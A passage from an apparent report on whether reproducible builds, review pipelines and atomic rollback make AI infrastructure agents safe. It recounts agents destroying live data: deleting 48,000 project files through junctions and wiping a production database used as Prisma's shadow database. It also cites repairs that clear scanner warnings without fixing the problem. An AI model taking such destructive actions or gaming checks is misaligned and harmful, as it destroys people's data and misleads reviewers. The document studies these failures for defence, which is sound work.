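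The researchers searched about 86,000 of the mismatched packages for four common causes. They found build dates in 14.8%, environment variables (such as one giving the number of processor cores) in 2.2%, random build identifiers in 2.2%, and details of the machine's operating system in 1.3%. Together these accounted for just under a fifth of the packages, so most of the mismatches remain unexplained. People often fixed mismatches by accident. In a sample of 100 fixes, 93 did not mention reproducibility, and 76 were routine package updates.

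These figures somewhat overstate how reproducible Nix is. The researchers took source code and dependencies from the project's own store of past builds, so they didn't measure how often source code had disappeared from the internet, or how differences might build up if someone rebuilt everything from scratch. The rates are also per package, so at 95%, an installation of 500 packages would contain about 25 that differ.

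Comparing Nix's 99% directly with Docker's 72% would be unfair because the Docker builds had to fetch their packages again, although being able to fetch the right inputs years later is much of the point of Nix. For an agent's trial, the 99% matters more than the 91%, because an operator can nearly always recreate an old environment with the versions it had. By this measure, premise 2 seems to hold for software if a team pins its inputs, which most Dockerfiles in these studies didn't do.

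### Fidelity and isolation

A running system includes data and connections to other systems as well as software. A copy is safe to experiment on only if it is faithful, meaning that it behaves like the original, and isolated, meaning that nothing done to it affects the original. An empty database on a laptop is well isolated but not very faithful. A second web server connected to the production database is faithful but not isolated, because it can change production data.

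Running identical software makes a copy only partly faithful to the original. A container uses the kernel (the core of the operating system) of the machine it runs on, so the same image may behave differently on a laptop and a cloud server. A copy of the software also lacks several other things, and supplying them can weaken isolation.

| Missing from the copy | A fault that the trial could miss | Risk in supplying it |
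|---|---|---|
| Production data | A change to a table takes a moment on 100 rows and blocks a table of two million for minutes | Customers' records now exist in a second place |
| Traffic | An overloaded service looks healthy because it has no users | Replayed requests may send real emails or place real orders |
| Secrets | The live password lacks a permission that the change needs | A copy with live passwords can alter live systems |
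| Outside services | A payment company's test service accepts a request that the real one rejects | A real request charges a real card |
| Timing | Two programs interfere with each other only while a nightly job is running | Scheduled jobs on the copy may contact real customers |

When Nix builds a package, isolation and fidelity support each other, because keeping out undeclared software helps make the result repeatable. In a copy of a running service, they tend to conflict, because the easiest way to make the copy behave like production is to connect it to production, which makes it less isolated.

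This can happen without anyone deciding on it. Wisp's *How to Forensically Investigate a Database Wipe* describes an agent working in a Git worktree, a second folder in which a developer can edit the same project without disturbing the first. The folder had a settings file containing the production database's address. The agent did not look for the address, but its database command used it and wiped the live data. Engineers had already limited Wisp's automated pipeline to two safe database commands. Without the settings file, the agent's command would have reached a local database and done no damage.

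Prisma, which makes database tools, plans a service for testing changes on production data with less risk. Madden (2026), in *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database*, says the service will copy the production database, apply a proposed change to the copy and report what happened. The agent needs only permission to request the trial and never holds the database password. Madden promises that users will know "with certainty" whether the change is safe, which is too strong. No customers use the copy, so a change could finish quickly there and then stall in production while it waits for other programs to release the table.

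### The deletion of 48,000 files

In September 2026, a developer was using Claude Code to repair software that analyses historical stock-option data. InternetUA's *«Я щось зламав»* (2026) reports that the instructions were to copy the necessary files, correct and test the copies, and leave the original working environment alone, which is what premise 2 recommends. Ten of the eleven tasks went well. The last was to rebuild the test copy, called the mirror.

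*«Я кое-что сломал». Claude признался после удаления 48 тысяч файлов* (Antipov, 2026) gives the fullest account of what followed. The agent found that an existing script couldn't update the mirror in place, so it wrote its own script to delete the old mirror. The mirror contained 614 Windows junctions, links that look like ordinary folders but lead to another place on the disk, in this case the live files. The script followed the junctions and deleted the files it found there, but left the junctions themselves intact.

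Its log recorded 55,550 deleted files, of which 7,332 belonged to the old mirror. The other 48,218 belonged to the developer's live project and, according to TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’*, were deleted in 103 seconds. The deletion also reached the folder where Git keeps its history, so Git could still list the names of thousands of files but no longer had their contents. The developer had no up-to-date copy elsewhere. This account comes from the developer's since-deleted Reddit post, and nobody has independently confirmed the scale of the loss.

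Isolation failed here because the mirror's links led to the real files, which also gave it excellent fidelity. SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* attributes the loss to the agent's failure to recognise the links, and a more careful script would have removed each junction without entering it. But the mirror was unsafe from the start, because correcting a file behind a junction during one of the earlier tasks would have changed the live project even if nothing was deleted.

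Immutable practice would probably have prevented the loss if the mirror had been a container. Building an image copies files into it, and removing a container deletes only the container's own files. However, developers often attach large folders from the host machine instead of copying them. If the container can write to an attached folder, a script inside it can do the same damage. Attaching the folder as read-only would prevent that. Nix relies heavily on links too, but they are much safer because Nix makes everything in its store read-only.

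Replacing things instead of altering them wouldn't have helped by itself, because the agent was already doing that. It caused the harm by deleting an old copy to make way for a new one. Immutable infrastructure deletes components all the time, so it needs a way to delete them without reaching anything else. Containers provide this, unlike a folder full of links. Claude Code has a sandbox that limits which files its commands can reach, but Antipov notes that the built-in version doesn't work on Windows without WSL2, Microsoft's system for running Linux inside Windows.

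Agents seem to make this kind of mistake often when cleaning up. Tom's Hardware's *Claude Opus 5 mistakenly deletes dev’s entire profile directory during routine backup* reports that an agent mistook a user's home directory for a temporary backup and deleted it. Tom's Hardware's *Claude nukes a developer's 700 GB home directory while testing deletion safeguards* describes an agent that deleted a home directory while testing protections against such deletions. These reports can't show how often such mistakes happen, because news outlets don't cover the test copies that agents delete correctly.

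### The production database used as a test database

On 28 July 2026, an agent running Claude Opus 5 erased the database of a personal web project. Antipov (2026) reports in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»* that the developer had connected the agent directly to the live database, hosted by Supabase, and let it run commands and fix problems by itself.

The project used Prisma to manage migrations, which are changes to the structure of a database's tables. Before planning a migration, older versions of Prisma needed a second, disposable database, called a shadow database. At the start of every run, Prisma emptied the shadow database without requiring confirmation, because its contents were supposed to be worthless. It then replayed every earlier migration there to work out what the real database should look like. Prisma often created the shadow database automatically, but with some hosting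 companies the user had to supply its address.

The agent ran `prisma migrate diff` and gave the live database's address as the shadow database. Prisma clears any database it is given as a shadow database, so all 22 tables were lost or reset. The lost data included the site's users, reviews and ratings, and nearly 130 entries about software tools. Part of the data survived in backups and other sources, and AI Incident Database's *Incident 1676* (2026) reports that the developer later recovered or rebuilt most of the content.

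The command's name probably contributed to the mistake, since `kubectl diff` and `terraform plan` are harmless previews and an agent could reasonably expect the same of `migrate diff`. The command was harmless to the database under comparison, but Prisma made the comparison using a second database that it treated as disposable, and the agent had supplied the original instead of a copy.

Isolation failed completely because there was no copy. Fidelity would also have been a problem, because the project's migrations folder was out of date and contained nothing about two live tables, `BlogPost` and `ApiKey`. That is why those two tables vanished altogether, while Prisma recreated others empty. A proper shadow database would have prevented the data loss, but the replay would still have left out both tables, and the agent would have planned its repair from an inaccurate model of the database.

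Building images and replacing containers wouldn't have helped, because the database was outside any image. Strict GitOps would have helped, because the agent would have had no password for the live database and couldn't have logged in to it, whatever address it typed. So the protection would have come from limits on access, which a team can impose without adopting any other part of immutable infrastructure.

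Madden, writing for Prisma, argues that such losses are failures of tools rather than of agents, and describes a new version, Prisma 8, which has no shadow database. It plans a migration by comparing two written descriptions of the tables, without connecting to any database. This removes the cause of the July accident. Prisma 8 also stores a marker in each database that records which version of the description it matches, and a migration will not run unless the marker is the expected one. Madden says this check will catch a wrong address.

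The version check often works, but it can't distinguish production from a faithful test database, because both are at the same version and have the same marker. If an agent used the live address by mistake, a migration meant for the test database would run on the live one, though the damage would be limited to what that migration does. A password that works only on the test database avoids this problem, because the agent would get an error message instead.

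## Reviewing an agent's change before it is applied

Premise 3 is that a reviewer or a checking program can catch a harmful change before it takes effect. The command that emptied the Supabase database in July 2026 ran as soon as the agent issued it. If the agent had only been able to propose the command, someone might have noticed the production address before it ran.

People can review commands too, and a single `kubectl scale` is easy to judge. A repair made of several commands is harder to review, because the agent chooses each one after reading the previous one's output. Nobody can read the whole repair in advance, and someone who approves it step by step doesn't know what the later steps will be. The text of a command may also reveal little about its effect. For example, `terraform destroy` doesn't list the resources it will delete, which depend on the state file.

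When an agent declares a change in a file, the reviewer can see which lines differ from the previous version and then check Terraform's plan for deletions. In the DataTalks.Club incident, the plan for `terraform destroy` would have included the course database. Terraform can also export the plan as structured data, so a program can check it against rules before anyone reads it.

### One change from draft to result

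Suppose a security scanner reports that a shop keeps its order database on AWS without encryption, and the team asks an agent to fix it. The agent changes one line:

```
 resource "aws_db_instance" "orders" {
-  storage_encrypted = false
+  storage_encrypted = true
```

A reviewer who saw only this would probably approve it. The plan, slightly shortened, is more alarming:

```
  # aws_db_instance.orders must be replaced
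-/+ resource "aws_db_instance" "orders" {
      ~ storage_encrypted = false -> true # forces replacement
    }

Plan: 1 to add, 0 to change, 1 to destroy.
```

AWS can't turn on encryption for an existing database of this kind, so Terraform would delete the database and create a new one that is encrypted but empty.

The team can block such changes with a rule. Open Policy Agent is a program that checks structured data against rules written in a language called Rego. This rule rejects any plan that deletes a database of this type:

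```
package terraform

deny contains msg if {
  some r in input.resource_changes
  r.type == "aws_db_instance"
  "delete" in r.change.actions
  msg := sprintf("%s would be deleted", [r.address])
}
```

Terraform records a replacement as a deletion and a creation, so the rule catches both replacements and plain deletions. The rule doesn't cover storage buckets or other kinds of database, and the team needs a way to make exceptions for databases it wants to delete. Terraform's own `prevent_destroy` setting gives similar protection, but it is in the file that defines the database, so the agent could remove it in the same edit.

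After the rule rejects its first attempt, the agent proposes a snapshot of the database, an encrypted copy of the snapshot, and a second database restored from that copy. The new plan has three additions and no deletions. In a well-separated pipeline, the proposal then goes through these steps:

| Step | Who does it | Credentials |
|---|---|---|
| Edit the files and propose the change | The agent | Can write to its own branch of the repository, but has no cloud password |
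| Compute and save the plan | A pipeline job | Can read the cloud account and the state file |
| Check the plan against the rules | Open Policy Agent | None |
| Approve the change | An engineer | Can approve changes to the main branch |
| Apply the saved plan | A second pipeline job | Can change the cloud account |
| Confirm that the new database works | The agent | Can read monitoring data |

The planning job should have read access only, because Terraform can run programs named in the configuration while it plans.

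A later change moves the shop to the new database. The team could still lose data at this step, even though neither plan deletes anything, because any orders that customers place after the snapshot exist only in the old database. The plan doesn't show this. A reviewer who knows how the shop works would ask the team to stop taking orders during the move.

### How good agents' infrastructure code is

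A review has more errors to catch when the agent writes worse code. In *IaC Generation with LLMs*, Nekrasov, Fossati and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o, a 2024 model, to write Terraform code for 458 descriptions of AWS infrastructure. Terraform could produce a plan from only 37% of the programs, and for 27.1% of all the programs the planned resources also matched the request. Most of the technical errors involved settings that Terraform's AWS plug-in doesn't accept. GPT-4o had usually made these up. Of 326 unsupported arguments, 309 had never existed and 17 were out of date.

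The researchers then gave the model relevant documentation, organised by resource and setting. In the best version, 83.2% of the programs passed the first test and 62.6% passed both. But among programs that produced a plan, the share that matched the request rose only from 73% to 75%. Terraform rejects invented arguments before they reach a reviewer, who still has to catch working plans for the wrong thing. The documentation barely reduced the share of plans with that problem.

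Newer models do better. *Verifier-First Evaluation of Agentic LLMs for Infrastructure-as-Code Generation* (Jouini, 2026) tested models on 186 updated tasks from the same benchmark. With one attempt and no documentation, GPT-4o solved 41.4% and GPT-5.4 solved 62.4%. GPT-4o reached 84.4% when it could look up documentation and retry up to three times using the checkers' error messages. Jouini didn't give GPT-5.4 the same help, which would presumably have raised its score too. A pipeline that plans and checks every proposal already produces such error messages, so it can help improve an agent's code as well as reject it.

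Operations agents more often edit existing code than write it from scratch. *SWE-InfraBench* (Tarasova, Balp-Straffon and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 100 edits to projects built with the AWS Cloud Development Kit, which generates declarative templates from ordinary programming languages. The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, completed 34% of the edits in one attempt. The newest models in the main comparison date from the first half of 2025, so the result is weak evidence about current agents.

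The security figures look worse, partly because some tests used requests designed to lead to insecure code. Firouzi, Bhatt and Ghafari (2026), in *Can Developers rely on LLMs for Secure IaC Development?*, gave GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash 89 such requests, including one to protect passwords with the obsolete SHA1 algorithm. Only 7% of the results were secure. Explicitly telling the models to write secure code raised this to 17% for GPT-4o and 8% for Gemini. Much of the insecure code simply followed the request. It is more worrying for a reviewer that 75% of GPT-4o's answers and 56% of Gemini's contained a weakness and no warning about it.

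*Compared to What?* (Shaw, 2026) used three scanners to compare code written by models, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, with 634 templates written by people. In files of similar size, the models' code had 3.2 to 3.9 times as many findings per resource. About half of the prompts asked for something insecure, but every model still did worse than the human templates when Shaw excluded those prompts. The gap was widest in files with a single resource (4.9 times) and was not statistically significant in files with twenty or more. The human templates came from three public collections of production-style and reference code, which may well be tidier than what most companies run.

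Whether code passes a scan also depends heavily on which scanner is used. Vargas, Mansilha and Kreutz (2026), in *Security-First Evaluation of Text-to-Terraform*, told models exactly which rules two scanners would apply. Of the valid code that Claude Opus 4 wrote with this help, 92.5% passed Trivy and 23.1% passed Checkov. Code passed Trivy if the scanner found no problems of medium severity or above, but failed Checkov if it broke any rule.

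Agents' code looks better in real projects, where people choose the tasks and can correct the results. *Do AI Coding Agents Write Infrastructure as Code Like Humans?* (Barrak, Ksontini and Wehbe, 2026) covers 349,156 pull requests (proposed changes that others can review before merging). In 2,645 matched pairs from the same repositories, 10.4% of agents' pull requests and 10.3% of people's introduced a wasteful or poorly organised setup, such as a state file kept on one person's computer. This comparison didn't measure security. Agents' pull requests that developers submitted under their own names seemed to widen access permissions more often than people's did (14.2% against 9.8%), but the difference could be chance.

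Even within the same repository, maintainers merged agents' work less often than people's. The gap was 4.0 percentage points when a developer submitted the agent's work and 10.4 points when the agent's involvement was visible. It is hard to tell how many faults the reviewers caught, because most of the agents' rejected pull requests had no recorded reason.

### What a reviewer can miss

Reviewers get tired, and agents give them a lot to read. Barrak and colleagues found fewer than 100 infrastructure pull requests a month from agents before May 2025 and 8,057 in May 2026. Among the agent pull requests that developers submitted, the median changed 302 lines, compared with 71 for pull requests written by people. Someone reading the tenth long plan of the day could easily approve it on the agent's word, as Alexey Grigorev did with `terraform destroy`.

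One remedy is for people to concentrate on the riskier changes. Barrak and colleagues tentatively suggest leaving routine modifications to agents and looking more closely when agents create, extend, move or remove infrastructure. About a quarter of agents' extensions widened permissions, and roughly a quarter of their migrations and removals might have destroyed stored data. The second figure is uncertain because the researchers had very few confirmed cases to check their labels against. They also chose the thresholds after seeing the results. Choosing which changes to review by their size would be a mistake, since the edit that would have deleted the order database was one line long, and Shaw found the widest security gap in the smallest files.

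Plans can also get long. A shared module can affect hundreds of resources, and a dangerous replacement may be buried among harmless label changes. Automatic rules catch only problems that someone anticipated, but they handle long plans better than human reviewers do because they check every resource equally thoroughly. A program can also list deletions and replacements first for a person to read.

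A second language model could look for the rest, although the evidence is old. When Firouzi and colleagues asked GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash to analyse the security of real configuration files from GitHub, the models found 42% and 51% of the weaknesses. With step-by-step instructions, both found at least 67%. That makes them useful as an additional reviewer, but they still miss too much to be the only one.

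The hardest errors to catch are valid changes that don't do what was asked. In Nekrasov and colleagues' benchmark, GPT-4o was asked for a serverless cluster of Amazon's message-streaming service and wrote valid code for an ordinary cluster. In an example from *IaC-Guard-V* (2026), a scanner had found unencrypted disks, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 responded by turning off the machines' public network addresses. A reviewer might well accept that change because it looks like a security improvement, but it would have left the disks unencrypted. An automatic check caught this, and the model fixed the problem on its second attempt.

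An agent can also satisfy the scanner without fixing the problem. In the tests reported in *TerraProbe* (2026), 83.3% of repairs by language models cleared the scanner's warning, but only 39.6% produced a successful plan. Requiring a successful plan would therefore reject more than half of the repairs that satisfied the scanner. It would not catch deceptive repairs, which pass both checks but leave the problem in place. *TerraProbe* recommends comparing the plans from before and after the repair, and having a person judge whether changes to security policy do what they should.

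Teams can write some of their intentions as rules and show them to the agent. When GPT-4o had used up its retries in Jouini's experiment, 14 programs still broke a policy rule, and 11 of these passed once the model could read the rules. Most of the 11 had failed over arbitrary names, such as a storage bucket that had to be labeled `example`, so the rules helped mainly by telling the model what the checker required. An agent that can read a rule may also learn to satisfy its wording but not its purpose. Someone still has to compare the plan with the original request, and for the order database that person also had to know that customers would keep ordering.

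### When the applied change differs from the approved one

A pipeline may apply a plan hours after an engineer approves it. If it runs a plain `terraform apply`, Terraform computes a new plan from the files and resources as they are then, and nobody has approved that plan. To avoid this, the pipeline can save the original plan in a file and apply that file. Terraform rejects a saved plan if the state file has changed since the plan was made, but it can miss a change that someone made by hand in the web console, because the state file doesn't yet include it. The pipeline also has to cancel the approval if the agent edits its proposal afterwards.

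*KedgeFlow* (He and Yu, 2026) addresses the same problem for single actions on live systems. In its example, an agent has permission to drain a test machine (take it out of service) but tries to use that permission on a production database machine. Two tasks might also use one permission at the same time, or an agent might repeat an action because the reply to its first attempt was lost.

In KedgeFlow, the agent submits a proposal that specifies the action, the target and all the parameters, including the target's expected version. A separate controller checks the proposal against policy and signs a permission for exactly that request. The agent has no password for the live system, so it takes the permission to a gateway that can obtain one. The gateway compares the request with the permission, marks the permission as used in a shared record, checks that the policy is still current, and sends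 the request. The target should refuse the request if its version has changed. If the reply is lost, the permission stays used, so the agent can't simply try again.

In He and Yu's tests, 6,560 competing attempts to use 82 permissions produced exactly one success per permission. The gateway rejected requests with a changed target or changed parameters. When 32 calls tried to use the same permission at once, one went through. All these tests ran on one computer, with a scripted agent and a mock target, so they support the design but not its use in a real cloud. When the researchers gave the system a deliberately lax policy, it approved a harmful action and carried it out exactly as approved.

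Exact permissions don't prevent two approved actions from conflicting. If a service needs two of its three machines, two agents could each have a valid permission to drain a different machine, which would leave the service with only one. KedgeFlow leaves this problem for later work.

KedgeFlow doesn't require declarative files or images, so a team could use its approach with an agent that works entirely by commands. The approver would know that the agent could run only the approved command, but would see "drain this machine" without the computed list of consequences that Terraform's plan provides.

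### Products that separate proposing from applying

When Amazon introduced AWS DevOps Agent as a preview in December 2025, the agent investigated outages and wrote plans for fixing them, but engineers had to carry out the plans. During its 2025 preview, Microsoft's Azure SRE Agent could run in review mode, where it waited for approval before acting, or in autonomous mode, where it acted without approval. An approval step inside a product is a weaker safeguard than withholding the credentials the agent would need to make the change, because the approval step works only if the product enforces it every time.

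HashiCorp, which makes Terraform, also recommends automatic rules for agents. Its *Autonomous infrastructure* lists "policy enforcement" among seven capabilities companies need before they let agents run infrastructure, but offers no evidence on how well such rules work.

A small open project, Agentix, applies the idea to a single computer. It runs on NixOS, a version of Linux that builds the whole operating system from configuration files. Its developer describes it in a forum post, *Agentic control layer for NixOS that proposes patches instead of mutating directly*. The command `agentix propose` writes a change to the configuration files as a patch, with an explanation. `agentix verify` builds and tests the new system without switching to it, and `agentix apply` applies the patch once a person has approved it. Agentix stops if the repository contains uncommitted edits or the patch doesn't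 apply cleanly, and it logs every action.

Other NixOS users were mostly sceptical. One argued that with good version control it hardly matters whether an agent proposes a patch or edits the files directly, because its edits stay separate from anything already approved. This seems right, because editing a NixOS configuration file doesn't change the running system until someone builds the new version and switches to it. The switch is therefore the step to guard. If the agent's account can make the switch itself, no technical control enforces the approval.

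Another user asked what would stop the agent from disabling remote access to a server. A build wouldn't prevent this, since a configuration without remote access is valid. A person reading the patch could catch it, but the developer eventually wants Agentix to maintain a machine unattended within set rules. Preventing or undoing such a change would then depend on those rules and on NixOS's ability to return to an earlier version of the system.

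## How atomic rollback works and what it restores

Premise 4 is that operators can restore the whole earlier version quickly. A rollback does this best with an atomic switch, a change of version that takes effect completely or not at all. NixOS, the system that Agentix manages, is a clear example because it builds a whole operating system the way Nix builds a single package.

### A NixOS update, step by step

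Suppose an agent edits the configuration of a shop's server to use a newer release of the web server nginx, and then runs `nixos-rebuild switch`. The server is on version 41 of its configuration, and this will be version 42. (NixOS calls these versions generations.)

Nix first builds the new parts of version 42 in the Nix store, beside the files of version 41. In *NixOS*, Dolstra, Löh and Pierron (2010) counted 1,036 build actions for one laptop's software, settings files and start-up scripts. Nix doesn't overwrite anything the running system uses, so if the build fails, the server keeps running as before.

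Next, Nix changes a link, a small file that points to another place on the disk. Afterwards the links look like this (with invented, shortened hashes):

```
/nix/var/nix/profiles/system -> system-42-link
system-41-link -> /nix/store/b8k2...-nixos-system
system-42-link -> /nix/store/q0zv...-nixos-system
```

Before the update, the top line pointed to `system-41-link`. Nix creates the new link under a temporary name and then renames it over the old one. A Unix file system does the rename in a single operation, so the switch is atomic, and a program that follows the link finds either all of version 41 or all of version 42.

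NixOS then adds version 42 to the boot menu and makes it the default. Version 41 stays in the menu, so an operator can choose it even if version 42 won't start.

Up to this point, no running program has changed. The last step, activation, changes running programs in a fixed order, which NixOS's *What happens during a system switch?* describes. The command stops some services, runs a script that creates things such as user accounts, and then reloads, restarts and starts other services. It identifies which services to restart by their paths in the Nix store, because a service whose inputs have changed has a new path.

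Activation isn't atomic. For a moment the server might run the old database program alongside the new web server, which can cause errors. If the power failed at that moment, the machine would restart with one complete version or the other. Dolstra and colleagues therefore describe `nixos-rebuild boot`, which leaves activation until the next restart, as entirely atomic, and `switch` as slightly weaker. *Purely Functional System Configuration Management*, an earlier paper by Dolstra and Hemel, called upgrades "mostly atomic".

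To go back, the agent runs `nixos-rebuild switch --rollback`, which points the link at version 41 again and runs that version's activation script. This is fast because there is nothing to build or download, but the services restart again, and services from both versions briefly run together, as before.

### Where a NixOS rollback can fail

An operator can return only to a version that is still on the disk. NixOS keeps old versions until someone deletes them, and they take up space. A change to a basic library can require a second copy of nearly everything, which for the laptop in the 2010 paper meant almost 4 GiB instead of 2. An agent told to free disk space could reasonably delete the old versions, and would then have nothing to roll back to.

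The version that a rollback restores may also have a fault that went unnoticed while it was running. In the NixOS forum thread *How To*, one user describes adding service A in one live switch and service B, which needs A, in the next. B works at first because A is already running, but at the next restart both start at once and B fails. An operator who rolls back by restarting the machine may first discover this fault during an outage. Several people in the thread use `boot` and a restart for large updates, and `switch` only for small ones.

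Rollback also requires choosing which version to restore. *Please Stop Using `nixos-rebuild switch`* says that frequent switches fill the boot menu with versions until nobody can tell which was the last good one. Agents would make this worse, since those in *SREGym* often tried several repairs for a single fault. A better command for such attempts is `nixos-rebuild test`, which activates a configuration without adding it to the boot menu (NixOS Wiki's *Nixos-rebuild*). The agent can then add only the repair that works to the menu, and a restart discards the others.

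Rollback software can itself break. *Revert "NixOS `apply` script"* (Fancher) withdrew a change to NixOS that had stopped `nixos-rebuild switch` from updating the link. New versions no longer appeared in the boot menu on some machines, so a restart would presumably have loaded an older version without warning.

These are mostly maintenance problems. For software and settings files, NixOS comes close to satisfying premise 4, as long as someone keeps the old versions and occasionally tests a restart.

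### Partitions, containers and fleets

Other systems use the same idea with a different thing to switch.

| System | How a new version takes effect | How an operator goes back | What the rollback leaves alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| NixOS | One link changes, then services restart | Change the link back, or choose the old version at start-up | Databases, logs, users' passwords |
| Two partitions, as on Chromebooks and many Android phones | The update goes onto the unused partition, and the device restarts from it | Restart from the other partition | The user's data, which is stored separately |
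| Kubernetes rollout | Kubernetes replaces containers a few at a time | `kubectl rollout undo` | Port numbers in service objects, settings stored separately, databases |
| Two fleets of servers | A load balancer sends traffic to the new fleet | Send traffic to the old fleet again | Any database that both fleets use |

A device with two partitions never runs a mixture of versions, because it always restarts to change version, but it can go back only one version. NixOS offers a similar arrangement for machines that start from a complete image. It omits the script for switching versions live, so these machines can't change version without restarting.

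A Kubernetes rollout isn't atomic, since old and new containers answer requests side by side until it finishes. Kubernetes keeps the last ten versions of the template from which it makes a service's containers, and `kubectl rollout undo` starts a new rollout from an earlier version. The command restores only the template, so it wouldn't help if an agent had broken the shop by setting the wrong port in a service object, as in the earlier example, because the port is stored separately. Under GitOps, the reconciling program would also reverse the undo unless the agent made the same change in the repository.

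Running two versions at once can cause a fault that neither version has alone. In an example from AWS's *Ensuring rollback safety during deployments*, servers send each other regular signals, and a server closes a connection if it receives no signal for five seconds. An engineer changes the interval between signals to ten seconds. This works once every server has the new version, but until then, servers on the old version keep dropping their connections to the updated ones. Rolling back goes through the same mix of versions, so the dropped connections would continue until every server had the old version again.

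AWS recommends checking every deployment both forward and backward, and splitting such a change into two deployments. The first would make all servers wait longer, and the second would lengthen the interval. Each step is then safe to reverse on its own. An agent that rolled back both at once would bring the fault back, so the last version that worked is not always a safe rollback target.

Keeping two fleets avoids most of this mixing but temporarily requires twice as many servers. Hosting companies offer something similar through a button. On Railway, a rollback is available only while the customer's plan retains the old deployment, and it restores the image and the customer's own variables, which hold settings such as addresses and passwords (Railway's *Deployment Actions*). Vercel's *Performing an Instant Rollback on a Deployment* describes a confirmation screen with a reminder that databases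 and outside services may have changed since the earlier deployment.

### Terraform can stop halfway

Terraform has no equivalent of the NixOS link. It changes each resource with separate requests to the cloud provider, in dependency order, and works on several at once where it can. If a request fails, Terraform records what it has done so far and exits. It can't automatically roll back a partly completed `apply`, which may leave the infrastructure in an invalid state, according to HashiCorp's *Apply Terraform configuration*.

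Classmethod's *Recovered from remote state after Terraform apply failed midway* (2026) describes a Terraform run that failed while adding five resources, including an access role and two stored files. The run stopped partway through because the account could create files but lacked permission to label them. The problem did not appear in the plan because some missing permissions cause errors only when Terraform tries to use them. The engineer added the permission and ran Terraform again, without deleting anything by hand.

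This is a fairly good way to fail, because the state file listed what already existed and the second run could continue from there. A second run of a simple shell script might have created duplicates. But the agent has to know which resources the failed run created before it can sensibly choose between retrying, removing them and asking a person. Agent First CLI's *Partial Failure Output* gives a hypothetical example in which the fourteenth of 20 resources fails, leaving thirteen that exist and cost money.

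HashiCorp's *Terraform Rollback and Infrastructure Recovery Best Practices* recommends returning to an earlier configuration by reversing the change in Git, reading the new plan, and applying it. This applies a new change, which can stop halfway like any other and may not restore what the team had.

The order database from the section on review shows why. Suppose the team had applied the one-line encryption change, and Terraform had replaced the database with an empty one. If the team then reversed the line in Git, the plan would show another replacement, and Terraform would replace the empty encrypted database with an empty unencrypted one. This would restore the original configuration but not the orders.

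Restoring an old state file changes only Terraform's record of the infrastructure, not the infrastructure itself, so it isn't a rollback either. HashiCorp warns that if the restored file doesn't match the configuration, Terraform may make unintended changes at the next run. Grigorev's course platform was lost after an old state file replaced the current one.

### Burgess and Couch on undoing changes

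Terraform's lack of an undo command is not just an oversight. In *On system rollback and totalised fields*, Burgess and Couch call the idea of a general undo button for software a "persistent myth", and part of their argument is simple arithmetic. Take a change that turns a setting *x* into

*y* = *ax* + *b*

If a change turns a setting *x* into *y* = *ax* + *b*, the change that undoes it is *x* = (*y* − *b*)/*a*. Adding 4 to a setting is the case *a* = 1, *b* = 4, and subtracting 4 undoes it. Setting the value to 80 is the case *a* = 0, *b* = 80, and undoing that would require dividing by zero. The result is 80 for every starting value, so the old value is lost unless someone wrote it down.

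An agent that works by running commands can't rely on undoing its work by running the opposite of each command in reverse order. In the wrong-port example, a shell command replaced `app:8000` with `app:80` in a settings file. If another line already contained `app:80`, the opposite command would change both lines to `app:8000`, and that other line would now be wrong.

Even changes that have an opposite may not undo cleanly. Burgess and Couch distinguish a journal, which lists the changes someone meant to make, from a history, which records every state the system was actually in. Suppose an agent raises the number of worker processes in a web server from 10 to 14, and a colleague, unaware of this, adds two more, making 16. Undoing the agent's journal subtracts 4 and leaves 12, a number nobody chose. Restoring a saved copy of the settings gives 10, but it also discards the colleague's change,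 which may have been needed. There is no mathematical way to decide which result is right, and Burgess and Couch regard such choices as matters of policy.

They also give an example of damage that changing settings cannot repair. Someone removes a firewall and a virus infects the machine. Putting the firewall back restores the original configuration, but the machine is still infected.

Their alternative to going backwards is a convergent correction, which applies the state that is wanted now.

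This argument doesn't rule out NixOS rollback, though it is sometimes taken to show that all rollback is impossible. Pointing the link at version 41 sets the system to a saved version regardless of the current one, rather than reversing the agent's edits one by one. This is the operation Burgess and Couch recommend, with an old version as the desired state. They accept that a saved state can be restored even when the change since then has no inverse. The Nix store is also read-only, so unrecorded changes to version 41 are unlikely.

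Burgess and Couch do refute the belief that such a restoration undoes everything that happened in the meantime. They argue that rollback has no well-defined meaning without "full system closure", which would require a record of everything that the system exchanges data with. The files in the Nix store more or less meet this condition, but a shop with a database and customers doesn't. Burgess and Couch add that restoring part of a system can leave it in a state that it was never in before and that nobody intended. This risk applies when an operator rolls back a server's software but not its data.

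### The claim that rollback makes agents safe

In *NixOS automation with AI* (2025), a forum user proposed making a language model the only administrator of a NixOS machine, connected over SSH from a separate computer. To add a requested service, the model would write a patch and run `nixos-rebuild dry-activate` to show which services would change. It would switch to the new version after a person approved, and roll back if a health check failed within a few minutes. The user called this rollback "instantaneous and 100 % reliable" and thought the worst outcome was losing one version.

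Another user replied that this was "a bit of a lie we tell to kids", because databases keep their changes after a rollback, and so do other servers that have already received messages from this one. This user thought the best available guarantee was Nix combined with file system snapshots, and that most of the work would be writing tests strict enough to let a model act freely. Someone else pointed out that an administrator sometimes has to delete a service's old data, which no NixOS version contains. The proposal also required a person to approve each change beforehand, so it did not rely on rollback alone.

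Garbas argues in *Making Mistakes Is Human (and AI)* that an agent has to be slow and careful if its changes are permanent, but can take more risks if it can undo a failed deployment in seconds. In Garbas's hypothetical example, an agent updates ten web servers, sees health checks fail on three, and returns all ten to the previous version within seconds. This is accurate for the software on those servers, and it is much easier than working out by hand what the agent changed on each one.

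Garbas concedes that Nix won't stop an agent from corrupting a database with bad SQL. Garbas also promises rollback with "no downtime, no data loss", but the essay's diagram contains a counterexample. In the diagram, the faulty third version of a server upgrades the PostgreSQL database from release 15 to 16, and an arrow leads back to the second version. PostgreSQL 15 can't read release 16's data files. NixOS normally gives each major release its own data folder, and someone has to convert the data during the upgrade. If the old folder is intact, a rollback starts PostgreSQL 15 with the data as it was before the conversion. Any data written since then, such as new orders, is in release 16's folder, which PostgreSQL 15 doesn't use.

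### When the database has already changed

The agent doesn't have to upgrade the database program to cause this problem. Suppose version 1 of the shop's software keeps each customer's address in one column of the orders table, and version 2 divides it into three. The agent deploys version 2 at 2 p.m. with this migration:

```
ALTER TABLE orders ADD COLUMN street text,
  ADD COLUMN city text, ADD COLUMN postcode text;
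-- a script fills the three new columns from address
ALTER TABLE orders DROP COLUMN address;
```

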